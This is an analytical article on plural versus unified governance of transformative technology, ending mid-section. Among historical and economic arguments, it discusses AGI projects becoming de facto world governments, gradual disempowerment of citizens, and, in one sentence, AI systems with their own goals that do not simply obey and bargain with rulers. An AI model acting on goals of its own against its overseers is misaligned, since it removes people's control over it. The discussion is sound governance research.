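# Cultural and Jurisdictional Diversity and the Long-Run Governance of Transformative Technology

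## What the question is: many societies or one common order

Societies govern technology through laws, treaties, professional codes and custom. About two hundred states now do this separately, with no authority above them all. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether that is a danger or a protection, and the disagreement matters most when a technology is powerful enough to remake society. Independent societies can try different rules, and a bad choice by one need not be adopted by all. But one careless society may harm all the others, which common rules or a single authority might prevent. Most recent writing on the subject is about advanced artificial intelligence, with less on engineered biology and the settlement of space.

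### The terms

A *transformative technology* is one that changes society about as much as agriculture or industry did. The steam engine, with the factories and railways that followed it, is the obvious example. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, used the same comparison in 2016 to define transformative AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared that definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous, partly because it is unclear what would count as a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The comparison is imprecise, but it shows how large a change the term refers to. Farming and industry each changed how people were governed as well as how they ate and worked.

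A *jurisdiction* is a body with the final say over the rules in some territory or domain. Japan is one. Tokyo's city government also makes rules, but the national parliament can overrule it. A *plural order* is a world in which no single authority can overrule all the others. The present world is an example, because although the United Nations Security Council can bind most states, any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution aimed at itself.

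The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the contrary case a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and that people hardly noticed from day to day. The concept is broader than world government, but it excludes some world governments, such as a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach, or a world parliament that could not put down a rebellion.

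*Lock-in* is a state in which some values or institutions become practically impossible to change for a very long time. A world constitution that machines enforced and no later generation could amend would be an example. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose work started much of the present debate, wrote mainly about values. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, quotes the book's definition of value lock-in as an event that causes one value system, or a set of them, "to persist for an extremely long time".

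MacAskill has since found the term "lock-in" awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill points out that describing lock-in as a state nobody can escape leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. For example, if either the United States or China might come to dominate the world and one of them does, its form of government may keep changing for centuries, but the range of possible futures has permanently narrowed.

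### Number, variety and connection

"Diversity" in this debate can mean the number of independent rule-makers, the variety of people's values and customs, or, more loosely, how separate societies are. The last sense is about how much trade, travel, migration and news passes between societies.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. India is a single state, but its people follow several major religions, speak hundreds of languages and, in most of the country, marry and inherit under the separate laws of their religious communities. Eighteenth-century Europe had hundreds of sovereign or nearly sovereign states, yet their courts spoke French, intermarried and read the same books, though their peasants had much less in common. When Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, the number of jurisdictions rose by one, but the values of Czechs and Slovaks did not change overnight.

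Connection can also change on its own. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant noted with approval that Japan let only one European people, the Dutch, approach its shores and kept even them from talking to the inhabitants. Some sixty years later, American warships forced Japan to open its ports. Japan remained one jurisdiction and at first kept the same customs, but events elsewhere now affected it.

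Different arguments for diversity depend on the number of independent states, the variety of cultures, or the contact between societies, and an argument for one may not support another. If rival states are to hold each other in check, there must be several of them, and a mixture of cultures under one ruler is no substitute. Keeping many ideas of the good life alive requires variety, which a single tolerant state might supply. Bostrom remarks that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. Societies can learn from their neighbours only if they are in contact with them, though close contact may also reduce the differences between them.

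Bostrom's concept of a singleton combines number and variety. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would call the result a singleton even with no government above them, because the shared values and the people who hold them form an "agency" in a broad sense. That world could still contain many jurisdictions, so it is clearer to describe it as having high number and almost no variety.

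### Three senses of stability

"Stable" is just as ambiguous. It may mean *survival* (avoiding catastrophe), *persistence* (lasting unchanged), or *correctability* (staying able to notice mistakes and undo them).

A regime could last indefinitely and still be unable to correct its mistakes. MacAskill, in the essay for Forethought, imagines that Stalin in the 1950s could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI that closely imitated his personality. Stalin could then have lived on indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and the regime might never have ended without outside interference. Such a regime would persist almost perfectly, and it might even do well on survival if the copies were careful about plagues and nuclear weapons. But its mistakes would remain, because everyone with the power to undo them would share the outlook that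 produced them.

A world of quarrelling democracies with nuclear arsenals has nearly the opposite profile. Voters throw out governments, neighbours copy what works, and policy changes all the time, so the order scores low on persistence and high on correctability. Whether it avoids nuclear war for the next thousand years is a separate question. The senses also depend on each other at some points. Correction is impossible after extinction, and it requires some institutions to persist, since elections can remove bad rulers only as long as the rule that elections take place survives attempts to abolish it. MacAskill calls a larger version of this problem the lock-in paradox. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill writes that the world must lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of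 values".

A newer proposal combines elements of all three. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) describes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society has good prospects of reaching one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Its provisional features include very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it.

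### Where the question came from

The idea of one political authority for all humankind is ancient. In the early fourteenth century, Dante argued for a universal monarch because a dispute between two equal rulers needs a third above them to judge it. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals had to submit to a sovereign to escape a miserable state of nature, but he did not extend this argument to the sovereigns themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Hobbes saw less need for a ruler over sovereigns because people are less miserable in a world of many states than in a world with none.

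Kant made the argument that people still cite. He held that states that recognise no common law are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, since each judges its own case. *Perpetual Peace* nonetheless recommends a league of free states that would protect every member's freedom without ruling any of them. The league would aim to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. The essay's *First Supplement* argues that separate states, even quarrelling ones, are preferable to a merger under one superior power. The merger would end in a universal monarchy, and "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". The result would be a soulless despotism that stifles the seeds of the good and then collapses into anarchy because it is too large to govern.

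Kant wanted peoples to be many, varied and connected, and he believed that nature helps keep them separate. In his account, differences of language and religion keep peoples apart but also give them pretexts for war, while self-interest draws them together through commerce. As civilisation advances, this leads to a peace that rests on a balance between powers in lively competition, unlike the peace that despotism makes in "the burial ground of freedom".

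Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant kept a federation with coercive powers as his ideal and objected to forcing anyone into it, though many readers have concluded that he opposed a world state outright. Kant describes a world republic as correct in theory and calls the league of states its "negative surrogate", a second best under which war might always break out again. On Kleingeld's reading, even a despotic state is progress for individuals in a state of nature, who have no legal order to lose, but citizens of an existing state already live under laws, perhaps ones they gave themselves. A forced union would override their right to make their own laws, and the strongest member would probably write its terms. Kant took a harder line in the 1780s but later dropped it. In his mature view, a league comes first and anything closer must be voluntary.

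Technology became a serious part of the argument with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that the world needed a government with sole control of offensive weapons, according to the 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Bostrom's paper on the singleton widened the idea from governments to any order that can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off. Bostrom warned that a singleton stakes everything on one order, but judged it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. He also wrote that, given good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton "might be perpetually stable", a possibility Kant had ruled out.

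MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought these worries to a wide public. The book argues for longtermism, the view that the very long future should weigh heavily in what people do now, and treats value lock-in as one of the main ways that future could go wrong. If lock-in is coming anyway, MacAskill would rather the winning values were open-minded, but adds, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that removing the risk altogether "is even better". MacAskill therefore favors a "morally exploratory" world with political experiments, fairly free migration and perhaps charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules. The book also suggests international norms to stop any one country from growing too populous. Replying on Overcoming Bias the day the book was published, Hanson welcomed the experiments but objected that a central power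 strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself bring on the lock-in MacAskill fears.

### What advanced AI changes

No government has covered the whole world or lasted forever. Advanced AI makes the old question pressing because it may remove some of the reasons for these limits. Kant was confident that a universal monarchy would fall apart because it is hard to rule at a distance. Rulers have always needed officials to apply the law and soldiers to enforce it, but officials grow slack and soldiers change sides. Machines might do the same work without either problem. As for duration, MacAskill observes in the Forethought essay that rulers die, cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their aims after their death. AI could weaken each of these limits, though how far is disputed.

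AI may also determine who gets the chance to rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might become a de facto world government without anyone having founded one. By default, the project's governing board would decide what its AI systems obey. If those systems then improved AI fast enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project could outproduce every rival, disarm them and stop them from catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar do not treat this as certain. Nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated such an explosion would be, and in slower versions competitors soon catch up and the plural order continues.

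In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that if AI packs hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, a lead of a few months is in effect a lead of centuries. He also raises the opposite worry, that powerful AI might spread too widely and too quickly, and connects it with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future discovery could make mass killing easy for almost anyone.

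### The main positions

Defenders of a plural order give different reasons for it. The libertarian Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* stresses that people could not escape a bad world government by moving away, and that it might turn totalitarian. Hanson trusts competition between societies more than he trusts any body that would regulate it, though he fears that cultures may drift into norms that do not help them survive. The political theorist Michael Walzer, whose objection appears in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that a world state would homogenize distinct cultures that are valuable in themselves. John Rawls and most other liberal theorists think a world state is unnecessary and would rather give international institutions more authority.

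Einstein and the world federalists of the 1940s argued for a common order, wanting a single world government for the sake of peace. Bostrom supports one only conditionally, because a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt considers a world state inevitable, which is more a forecast than a recommendation.

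Several writers want a minimal common framework that leaves room for very different societies. Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" of many communities, in which anyone may leave their community and no community may impose its vision on the others. MacAskill considers the morally exploratory world a closely related idea. MacAskill and Hadshar add a plan in case AI leads to a world government. A coalition of democracies would run the first AGI project under an interim agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. Every country outside the coalition would receive a share of the benefits and credible assurances of its sovereignty.

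## How rivalry between states restrains their rulers

The most familiar argument for a plural order is that when people and money can cross borders, rulers who tax heavily or punish dissent lose revenue and talent to their neighbours. Fear of that loss gives them a reason to tax less, censor less and copy whatever makes the neighbours attractive. In a famous case, Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of France's Protestants in 1685. He also forbade them to leave, but some 200,000 left anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen. Within weeks of his decision, the ruler of Brandenburg had offered them land, tax exemptions and the right to worship in French.

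The refugees had skills that another ruler wanted, they managed to get out, Brandenburg let them in, and no agreement among Europe's rulers obliged anyone to send them back. If any one of these four conditions is missing, a world of many states may restrain its rulers no better than a single state would. Even with all four met, Louis did not change his policy, and no king restored French Protestants' civil status until 1787.

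### Exit and voice

The economist Charles Tiebout had American suburbs in mind when he developed the standard model of *exit*, or leaving one jurisdiction for another, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could reveal how much people want of a public good, meaning something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. If the government asks people what they want, they have a reason to understate it and let others pay. Tiebout answered that, at least for local services, people reveal their preferences when they choose where to live. A family that picks a suburb for its schools, and accepts the taxes that pay for them, shows how much it values them.

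Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions. People move freely to the community that suits them best, and they know what each community taxes and provides. They have many communities to choose from. Jobs don't limit where they live, because everyone is assumed to live on dividends. There are no *spillovers*, meaning that one community's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. For each set of services, there is a population at which the cost per head is lowest, because some resource is fixed. Tiebout's example is a town whose 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach and have 600, so the town cannot double in size. Finally, communities below their best size try to attract residents, and communities above it try to lose them.

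Under these conditions people choose among communities, and taxes work much like prices. Local officials don't need to be wise or even attentive for this to work, because towns that happen to offer what people want fill up, and a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar towns loses the job.

Tiebout knew that real people are neither perfectly informed nor perfectly mobile. If lifeguards everywhere win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach, but a family that never swims will leave only if the saving exceeds the cost of moving. The higher that cost, the more a town can overcharge before anyone leaves. Spillovers between towns also weaken the result. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour neglects the police. Tiebout accepted that large spillovers may justify joint government.

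Tiebout's assumptions fit suburbs much better than countries. There are far fewer countries, their languages differ, and most of them turn away most of the people who want to move there. Tiebout's suburbs also shared a national government that kept the peace and guaranteed that Americans could move between them. Taken literally, the model supports many jurisdictions inside a larger order with free movement more strongly than it supports a world in which every jurisdiction controls its own border.

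People who dislike how a firm or a state is run can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) calls the first response *exit* and the second *voice*, which includes complaint, protest and voting. Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched and the state covered the losses. A government may likewise be glad to see its critics leave if it does not need their taxes.

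In East Germany, exit both weakened and strengthened voice. More than two and a half million people had left by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest, and it later pushed dissidents out to the West. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, the new departures encouraged protests at home, and together they brought down the regime. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 because the case did not fit the simple view that exit weakens voice.

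### What exit does to a tax rate

A small example shows how much the ability to leave could matter. Suppose there are two identical countries, and people in each would earn 100 units of taxable income without taxes. With the border shut, people earn one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A tax rate *t* then brings in 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent. At that rate, people earn 50, the ruler takes 25 and they keep 25.

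If the border opens, income can move to the country with the lower tax rate. In this example, each percentage point of difference between the two rates moves two units of taxable income from the higher-tax country to the lower-tax one. Taxable income becomes 100 × (1 − *t* − 2(*t* − *n*)), where *n* is the neighbour's rate. If both rulers start at 50 percent, either can raise more revenue by cutting the rate to 33⅓ percent. Taxable income at home doubles to 100 and revenue rises from 25 to 33, while the neighbour's revenue drops to about 8. The neighbour then cuts in turn. The cuts stop when both rates reach 25 percent, where neither ruler gains by changing the rate again. Each ruler now collects a quarter less than with closed borders, and people keep more than twice as much.

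More generally, if *s* units of income move for each point of difference, the cutting stops at a rate of 1/(2 + *s*).

| Units that move per point of difference | Tax rate | Taxable income | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (closed border) | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 8 | 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |

People are best off in the bottom row if the money paid for palaces, but if it paid for schools and hospitals, a revenue of 9 may be far too little. The same pressure can lead governments to offer firms lax rules. Both rulers would do better if they agreed to stay at 50 percent. The example also leaves out war, which is a serious omission.

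### Europe's many states and China's one

The idea that rivalry made Europe free and rich goes back at least to Montesquieu in the eighteenth century. Its best-known modern versions are Eric Jones's *The European Miracle* (1981), Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) and Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019). Jones contrasted Europe's competing states with Asian empires whose rulers had less reason to restrain themselves, and thought that high taxes had slowed China's development. Mokyr focuses on dissent. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarizes his argument as being that political division gave Europe a competitive "market for ideas", which prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. Scheidel adds that no single ruler could shut down an innovation, and that military competition pushed states to improve their institutions.

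Galileo's last years fit Mokyr's account well. The Roman Inquisition condemned him in 1633 and banned his work, so in 1638 a Dutch printer published his book on mechanics in Leiden. The book mattered because scholars in Paris and London, who shared Latin and corresponded actively, could read it. Galileo's ideas needed contact between states to spread, as well as political division to protect them. In China, by contrast, scholars reached high office through a single examination on the Confucian classics, and an ambitious scholar who disliked it had no rival court to turn to.

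Taxes were much higher in divided Europe than in China, though they should have been lower if exit held rulers back. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, put the average revenue of the European states they compared at 58 grams of silver per head in 1750, against 11.8 grams in China. That was about 27 percent of a bare subsistence income in Europe and 6 percent in China. By 1780 the European average had risen to 77 grams and the Chinese figure had fallen to 9. Part of Europe's increase replaced feudal dues, local taxes and church tithes, so the burden on a peasant rose less than revenue did. Even so, Jones seems to have been wrong that taxes were lower in Europe.

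Ko and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which nobody can leave. The continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, and outsiders threaten it from one or both ends. Each ruler chooses where to put the capital and how large an army to pay for, and the army grows weaker with distance from the capital. Two rulers who share the line divide it where their armies are equally strong, so a ruler can gain taxpayers only by force, not by treating them well. If too little of the continent is protected, a revolution overthrows every ruler.

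In this model, an emperor who faces no outside threat spends nothing on the army, while two rival rulers always spend something because each must defend the border against the other. Much of that spending is waste, but the armies also keep outsiders away, so a divided continent protects at least as much of its territory as an empire does. An emperor who leaves some provinces exposed may find it cheaper to pacify them with low taxes than to defend them. Rivals already have large armies and face less danger of revolt, so they don't have this reason to keep taxes low.

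Rivalry pushes taxes down because people can leave for another state, and up because states need money for war. In early modern Europe, war seems to have had the stronger effect. Dutch taxes in 1750, at 189 grams per head, were more than three times the European average, yet the Dutch Republic had long been the continent's great refuge, taking in French Protestants, Descartes and Locke. Tiebout's model helps explain this, because people choose a place for everything it offers and may gladly pay more for safety and a free press. The European record is therefore stronger evidence that rivalry limits censorship than that it limits taxation.

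War may also have restrained rulers by making them bargain with their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who needed their subjects' money and military service had to give them rights in return. On this account, rivalry strengthened subjects' voice without anyone having to leave. This also helps explain why England, with its powerful Parliament, could tax so heavily.

### What rivalry cost, and what one comparison can prove

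Rivalry between European states also brought nearly constant fighting. The Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 killed millions, mostly through hunger and disease. A unified empire avoids wars between its own provinces, and Ko and colleagues accept that China grew faster than Europe in quiet times, but China's disasters were larger. They count five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and two in Europe, but warn that all such figures are speculative. One historian they cite estimates that China lost about 30 million people, roughly a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, when the Mongols conquered it. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable population collapse, the Black Death.

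A system of many states therefore seems more likely to survive than a single empire, because one defeat or rebellion does not bring everything down. But China also had more dangerous neighbours: it lay close to the steppe, whose horsemen could strike and retreat beyond reach, while forests and distance shielded Western Europe. The model's prediction of larger population swings likewise compares an empire under severe threat with a divided continent under mild threat. The historical contrast does not show how much of China's misfortune came from unity and how much from the Mongols.

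Nomadic attacks from the steppe may also explain China's unity. Ko and colleagues studied about two thousand years of Chinese history by decade and found that each additional nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run. Small states could not afford the defence needed against a common enemy on one side. Europe faced Vikings, Arabs and Magyars from different directions, and armies based near each frontier could respond better than armies sent from one distant capital.

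Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested a different explanation, made famous by Jared Diamond, that mountains, forests and ragged coasts kept Europe divided. Critics had pointed out that China is more mountainous. Even in its traditional farming heartland, about a third of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent in Europe. To test whether the position of the mountains matters more than their number, the team built a simulation that divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, or about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs in five-year steps to 1500 CE. Fertile hexagons get into more conflicts. States with more farmland usually win, but rough terrain and extreme temperatures make stalemate more likely, and border areas sometimes break away.

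The team ran the simulation thirty times and measured unity with an index that equals 1 when one state holds a whole region and 0.2 when five equal states share it. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and ended close to 1, while Europe was still at about 0.2 in the year 1500. Giving all land the same fertility made almost no difference. Removing the natural barriers let Europe unify too, a few centuries after China. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the team removed both the barriers and the differences in fertility. The Alps and Pyrenees separate several productive regions of similar size, whereas northern China has one large fertile plain from which a state could conquer the rest.

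This is evidence about why Europe stayed divided, not about whether division benefited Europe. The result helps a little with the second question by making it less likely that Europe stayed divided because its people were already freer or richer. But geography also affects trade, disease and farming, any of which could have influenced growth directly.

Song China (960 to 1279) is the standard counterexample. Its people used movable type, gunpowder weapons, the magnetic compass and paper money before Europeans did, and Jones himself thought that China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing in the fourteenth century". But the Song emperors had powerful rivals to the north and lost half their territory to one of them in 1127, so the Song can also be cited as evidence that rivalry brings progress. The timing is harder to reconcile with that view, because Europe already had 37 states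 in the year 600 and 114 by 1300, yet China was the more advanced of the two through most of those centuries.

Political division did not bring the same results outside Europe, so the number of states alone predicts little. Southeast Asia long consisted of many small, fragile states. For this reason, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues emphasize that Europe had middle-sized states, which were large enough to survive and build working institutions.

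Europe and China also differed in when people married, how they cared for the poor, what they taught their children and how they regarded inventors, and economic historians have built an explanation on each. Kenneth Pomeranz pointed instead to England's coal and Europe's colonies. With only two cases and so many differences, nobody can isolate the effect of rivalry. Individual stories such as Galileo's are better evidence than the overall comparison because they show the mechanism at work, although they cannot show that it decided the outcome.

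### Voting with one's feet

Ilya Somin, the law professor who wrote the Cato Institute's case against world government, considers choosing where to live a better form of political choice than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas people who choose where to live get what they choose and so have a strong reason to learn about it first. On this view, a democratic world government would take away the more effective of the two ways to choose a government.

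Somin concedes that a world government might instead open the borders that national governments now keep shut. Free movement among its provinces would then resemble Tiebout's suburbs more closely than anything that exists today. Somin doubts this would happen, since many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries. The largest example is China's household registration system, which limits migrants' access to public services in the cities where they work. In *Perils of World Government*, Somin also warns that a world government could organise its member states into a cartel that agrees not to compete for people and firms, much as the two rulers in the tax example would like to do.

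However, states can do some of this on their own. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin used the plan for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies as his example of harmful central control, and thought it unlikely to succeed without a world government or something close to one. Britain, Japan and most of the European Union have since put it into law. Having many states does not guarantee that they will compete, because they can coordinate much as firms in a market can fix prices.

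A more basic objection is that most people cannot move. The United Nations counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, less than 4 percent of the world's population. The poor cannot afford the journey, few countries would admit them, and the worst governments stop their people from leaving. Money moves far more easily, so the threat of exit may mainly lead governments to treat the rich well.

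*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, based on a survey of more than 500 households, offers a partial answer. A market can be competitive even if only a well-informed minority of customers compare prices, because sellers cut prices to win them and everyone else pays less too. Informed movers could put the same pressure on a town's government, which would benefit neighbours who never think of leaving.

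The few people who can leave protect the many who stay only when both groups want the same thing and the government cannot give it to one group alone. This works for a school or a police force, which a town must improve for everybody. It works less well where a government can treat movers and stayers differently. Italy, for instance, lets wealthy newcomers pay a fixed yearly sum in place of the normal tax on their foreign income, which does nothing for Italians who stay.

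### If rulers no longer need people

The people Louis XIV lost were valuable to Brandenburg because they paid taxes, made things and fought. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this reason for rulers to care about their people, even without a sudden takeover by machines. Modern states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need educated workers to tax, soldiers willing to fight, and officials and police, who might refuse an outrageous order. If AI systems do most of the work, produce most of the tax revenue and take over much of the policing, a government could neglect its people with little harm to itself.

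Their closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its population. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families, and people who pay no taxes have less influence over the government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, as well as Venezuela, live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies have been generous with subsidies and public jobs while allowing very little dissent. Their example suggests that people whom a state does not need may live comfortably as long as the rulers choose to be generous.

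Suppose the ruler in the tax example, who collects 18.75 from the population, now also draws 900 a year from state-owned data centres. The best tax rate on people is still 25 percent, because extra revenue is still worth having. But a censorship law that drove away a fifth of the people's taxable income would cost the ruler only 0.4 percent of all revenue, compared with a fifth without the data centres. Exit would therefore lose its force first as a check on censorship and repression, where the European evidence for it was strongest.

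In *Liberalism Forever*, a reply published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that the comparison with oil states misreads the theory behind it. Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop that theory in 1987, had in mind "rentier states" whose income comes from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. Income earned at home does not make a rentier state, however large it is. If citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on them for revenue. They could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers strike now. Even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that seized or taxed it and shared out the proceeds. Norway has enormous oil wealth and an attentive government, because its leaders still have to win elections and work with private firms.

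How reassuring this is depends on who owns the machines. Goldstein and Salib list a government-owned AGI among the possibilities and say that democratic politics might work very differently in that case. It would be close to Beblawi's model, especially if the government sold AI services abroad. If a few companies own the machines, the government depends on them, and their owners may want something quite different from the public. The owners' threat to stop production is also weaker than a strike by millions of workers, because a data centre is large, easy to find and attached to a power supply, and a state with automated police could take it over. Owners could protect themselves better by building the next one in another country, so exit would continue to protect capital while it protected nearly everyone else less and less.

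Broad ownership would turn out much better. Tiebout's odd assumption that everyone lives on dividends is useful here, because people with shares in the AI economy could take their income anywhere. With no job to hold them, they might move more easily than workers do today, and governments would want them as taxpayers. People who live on payments from their own government, by contrast, are a cost to it. That government might be happy to see them leave, and no other country would have a financial reason to take them in. So it matters a great deal whether redistribution gives people property they can take abroad or an allowance that stops when they leave.

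Norway found its oil in 1969, more than fifty years after all its adults had gained the vote, which suggests that a strong democracy can survive a windfall. That supports acting early, as *Position* recommends. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals, offices and army. It has never faced the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which the state could do without its workers.

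Goldstein and Salib rely on elections to make governments share the wealth, while Kulveit and colleagues suspect that elections have worked partly because rulers needed the voters for other things. Goldstein and Salib answer that revolt may remain possible, since new technology could give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might bargain with rulers as soldiers once did. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because the first would make everyone more dangerous to everyone else and the second assumes AI systems that do not simply obey.

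The reply also does not address the role of rivalry itself. For much of modern history, competition with other states gave rulers a reason to educate their people and extend their rights, because educated and willing people won wars and built industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competition to favour whichever states hand over the most to machines. A government that kept its army and civil service human for its citizens' sake would fall behind one that did not. Citizens would then have to rely for protection on votes and property rights that were secure before the change, and having many states would not by itself provide either.

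## How separate societies learn from each other's trials

Separate societies can help one another even when they are not competing for people or money, because each can see how the others' choices turn out. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries later gave to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the American regulator, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. By late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, thalidomide had harmed around 10,000 babies, very few of them American. Britain, which had no official body to check new drugs before sale, set one up in 1963. If one regulator had decided for the whole world, the outcome in every country would have depended on whether that regulator was as cautious as Kelsey.

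People sometimes describe many societies as many experiments. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. The argument is that societies make different choices, see each other's results, and copy what works. It also assumes, as Brandeis did, that a failed experiment hurts only the society that tried it.

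### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose twenty societies each have a 10 percent chance of finding a good way to govern a new technology. If they choose independently, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. A world government with a single try would have a 10 percent chance.

Variety makes it more likely that at least one society discovers the good arrangement, but a discovery in one place does not mean good government everywhere. On average, only two of the twenty societies succeed, so the expected share with the good arrangement is 10 percent, the same as if the whole world had made one choice together.

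Copying raises the expected share of societies that succeed. If a fraction *c* of the societies that failed adopt a success whenever one exists, that share becomes 0.10 + *c* × (*D* − 0.10), where *D* is the chance that at least one society discovers a success. The table gives the results for twenty societies that choose independently, follow five regional leaders, or all do the same thing.

| Independent choices | Chance of a discovery | Expected share if nobody copies | If half of the rest copy | If all copy |
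|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 10% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 25% | 41% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Having many jurisdictions is therefore not enough. Twenty governments that take their ideas from the same source may be no more useful than one, and even if all twenty develop their own ideas, most of their people will be no better off unless the governments learn from each other.

### What can go wrong between a trial and a copy

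The table assumes that everyone can recognise a success, which is often untrue. Suppose two of the twenty arrangements are good, and observers judge each arrangement correctly 80 percent of the time. On average they will recognise 1.6 of the good ones and mistake 3.6 of the other eighteen for good ones. More than two thirds of the apparent successes would be failures, so a government that copied the first one it saw would probably copy a failure. Longer records and repeated trials reduce this problem, but governments often have reasons to hide bad results. In 1958 Chinese officials reported record harvests from the new communes as a famine was beginning, and some foreign visitors believed them.

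Even a real success can be hard to copy. Argentina modelled its 1853 constitution closely on that of the United States, but it could not import the courts and political habits that made the American one work. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found something similar in a game. Players who could see which resources went into an item reproduced it easily, while those who saw only part of the recipe had to guess the rest.

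Copying also takes trust. In *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), simulated people who discounted evidence from their neighbours took longer to reach the truth. Rival states have good reason to discount each other's evidence, since each would like its own system to look successful.

### How closely the experimenters should be connected

There is reason to doubt that every society should hear about every result at once. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

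*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a medical example. Doctors can prescribe an old drug, which everyone knows works half the time, or a new one. The new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients. They then update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

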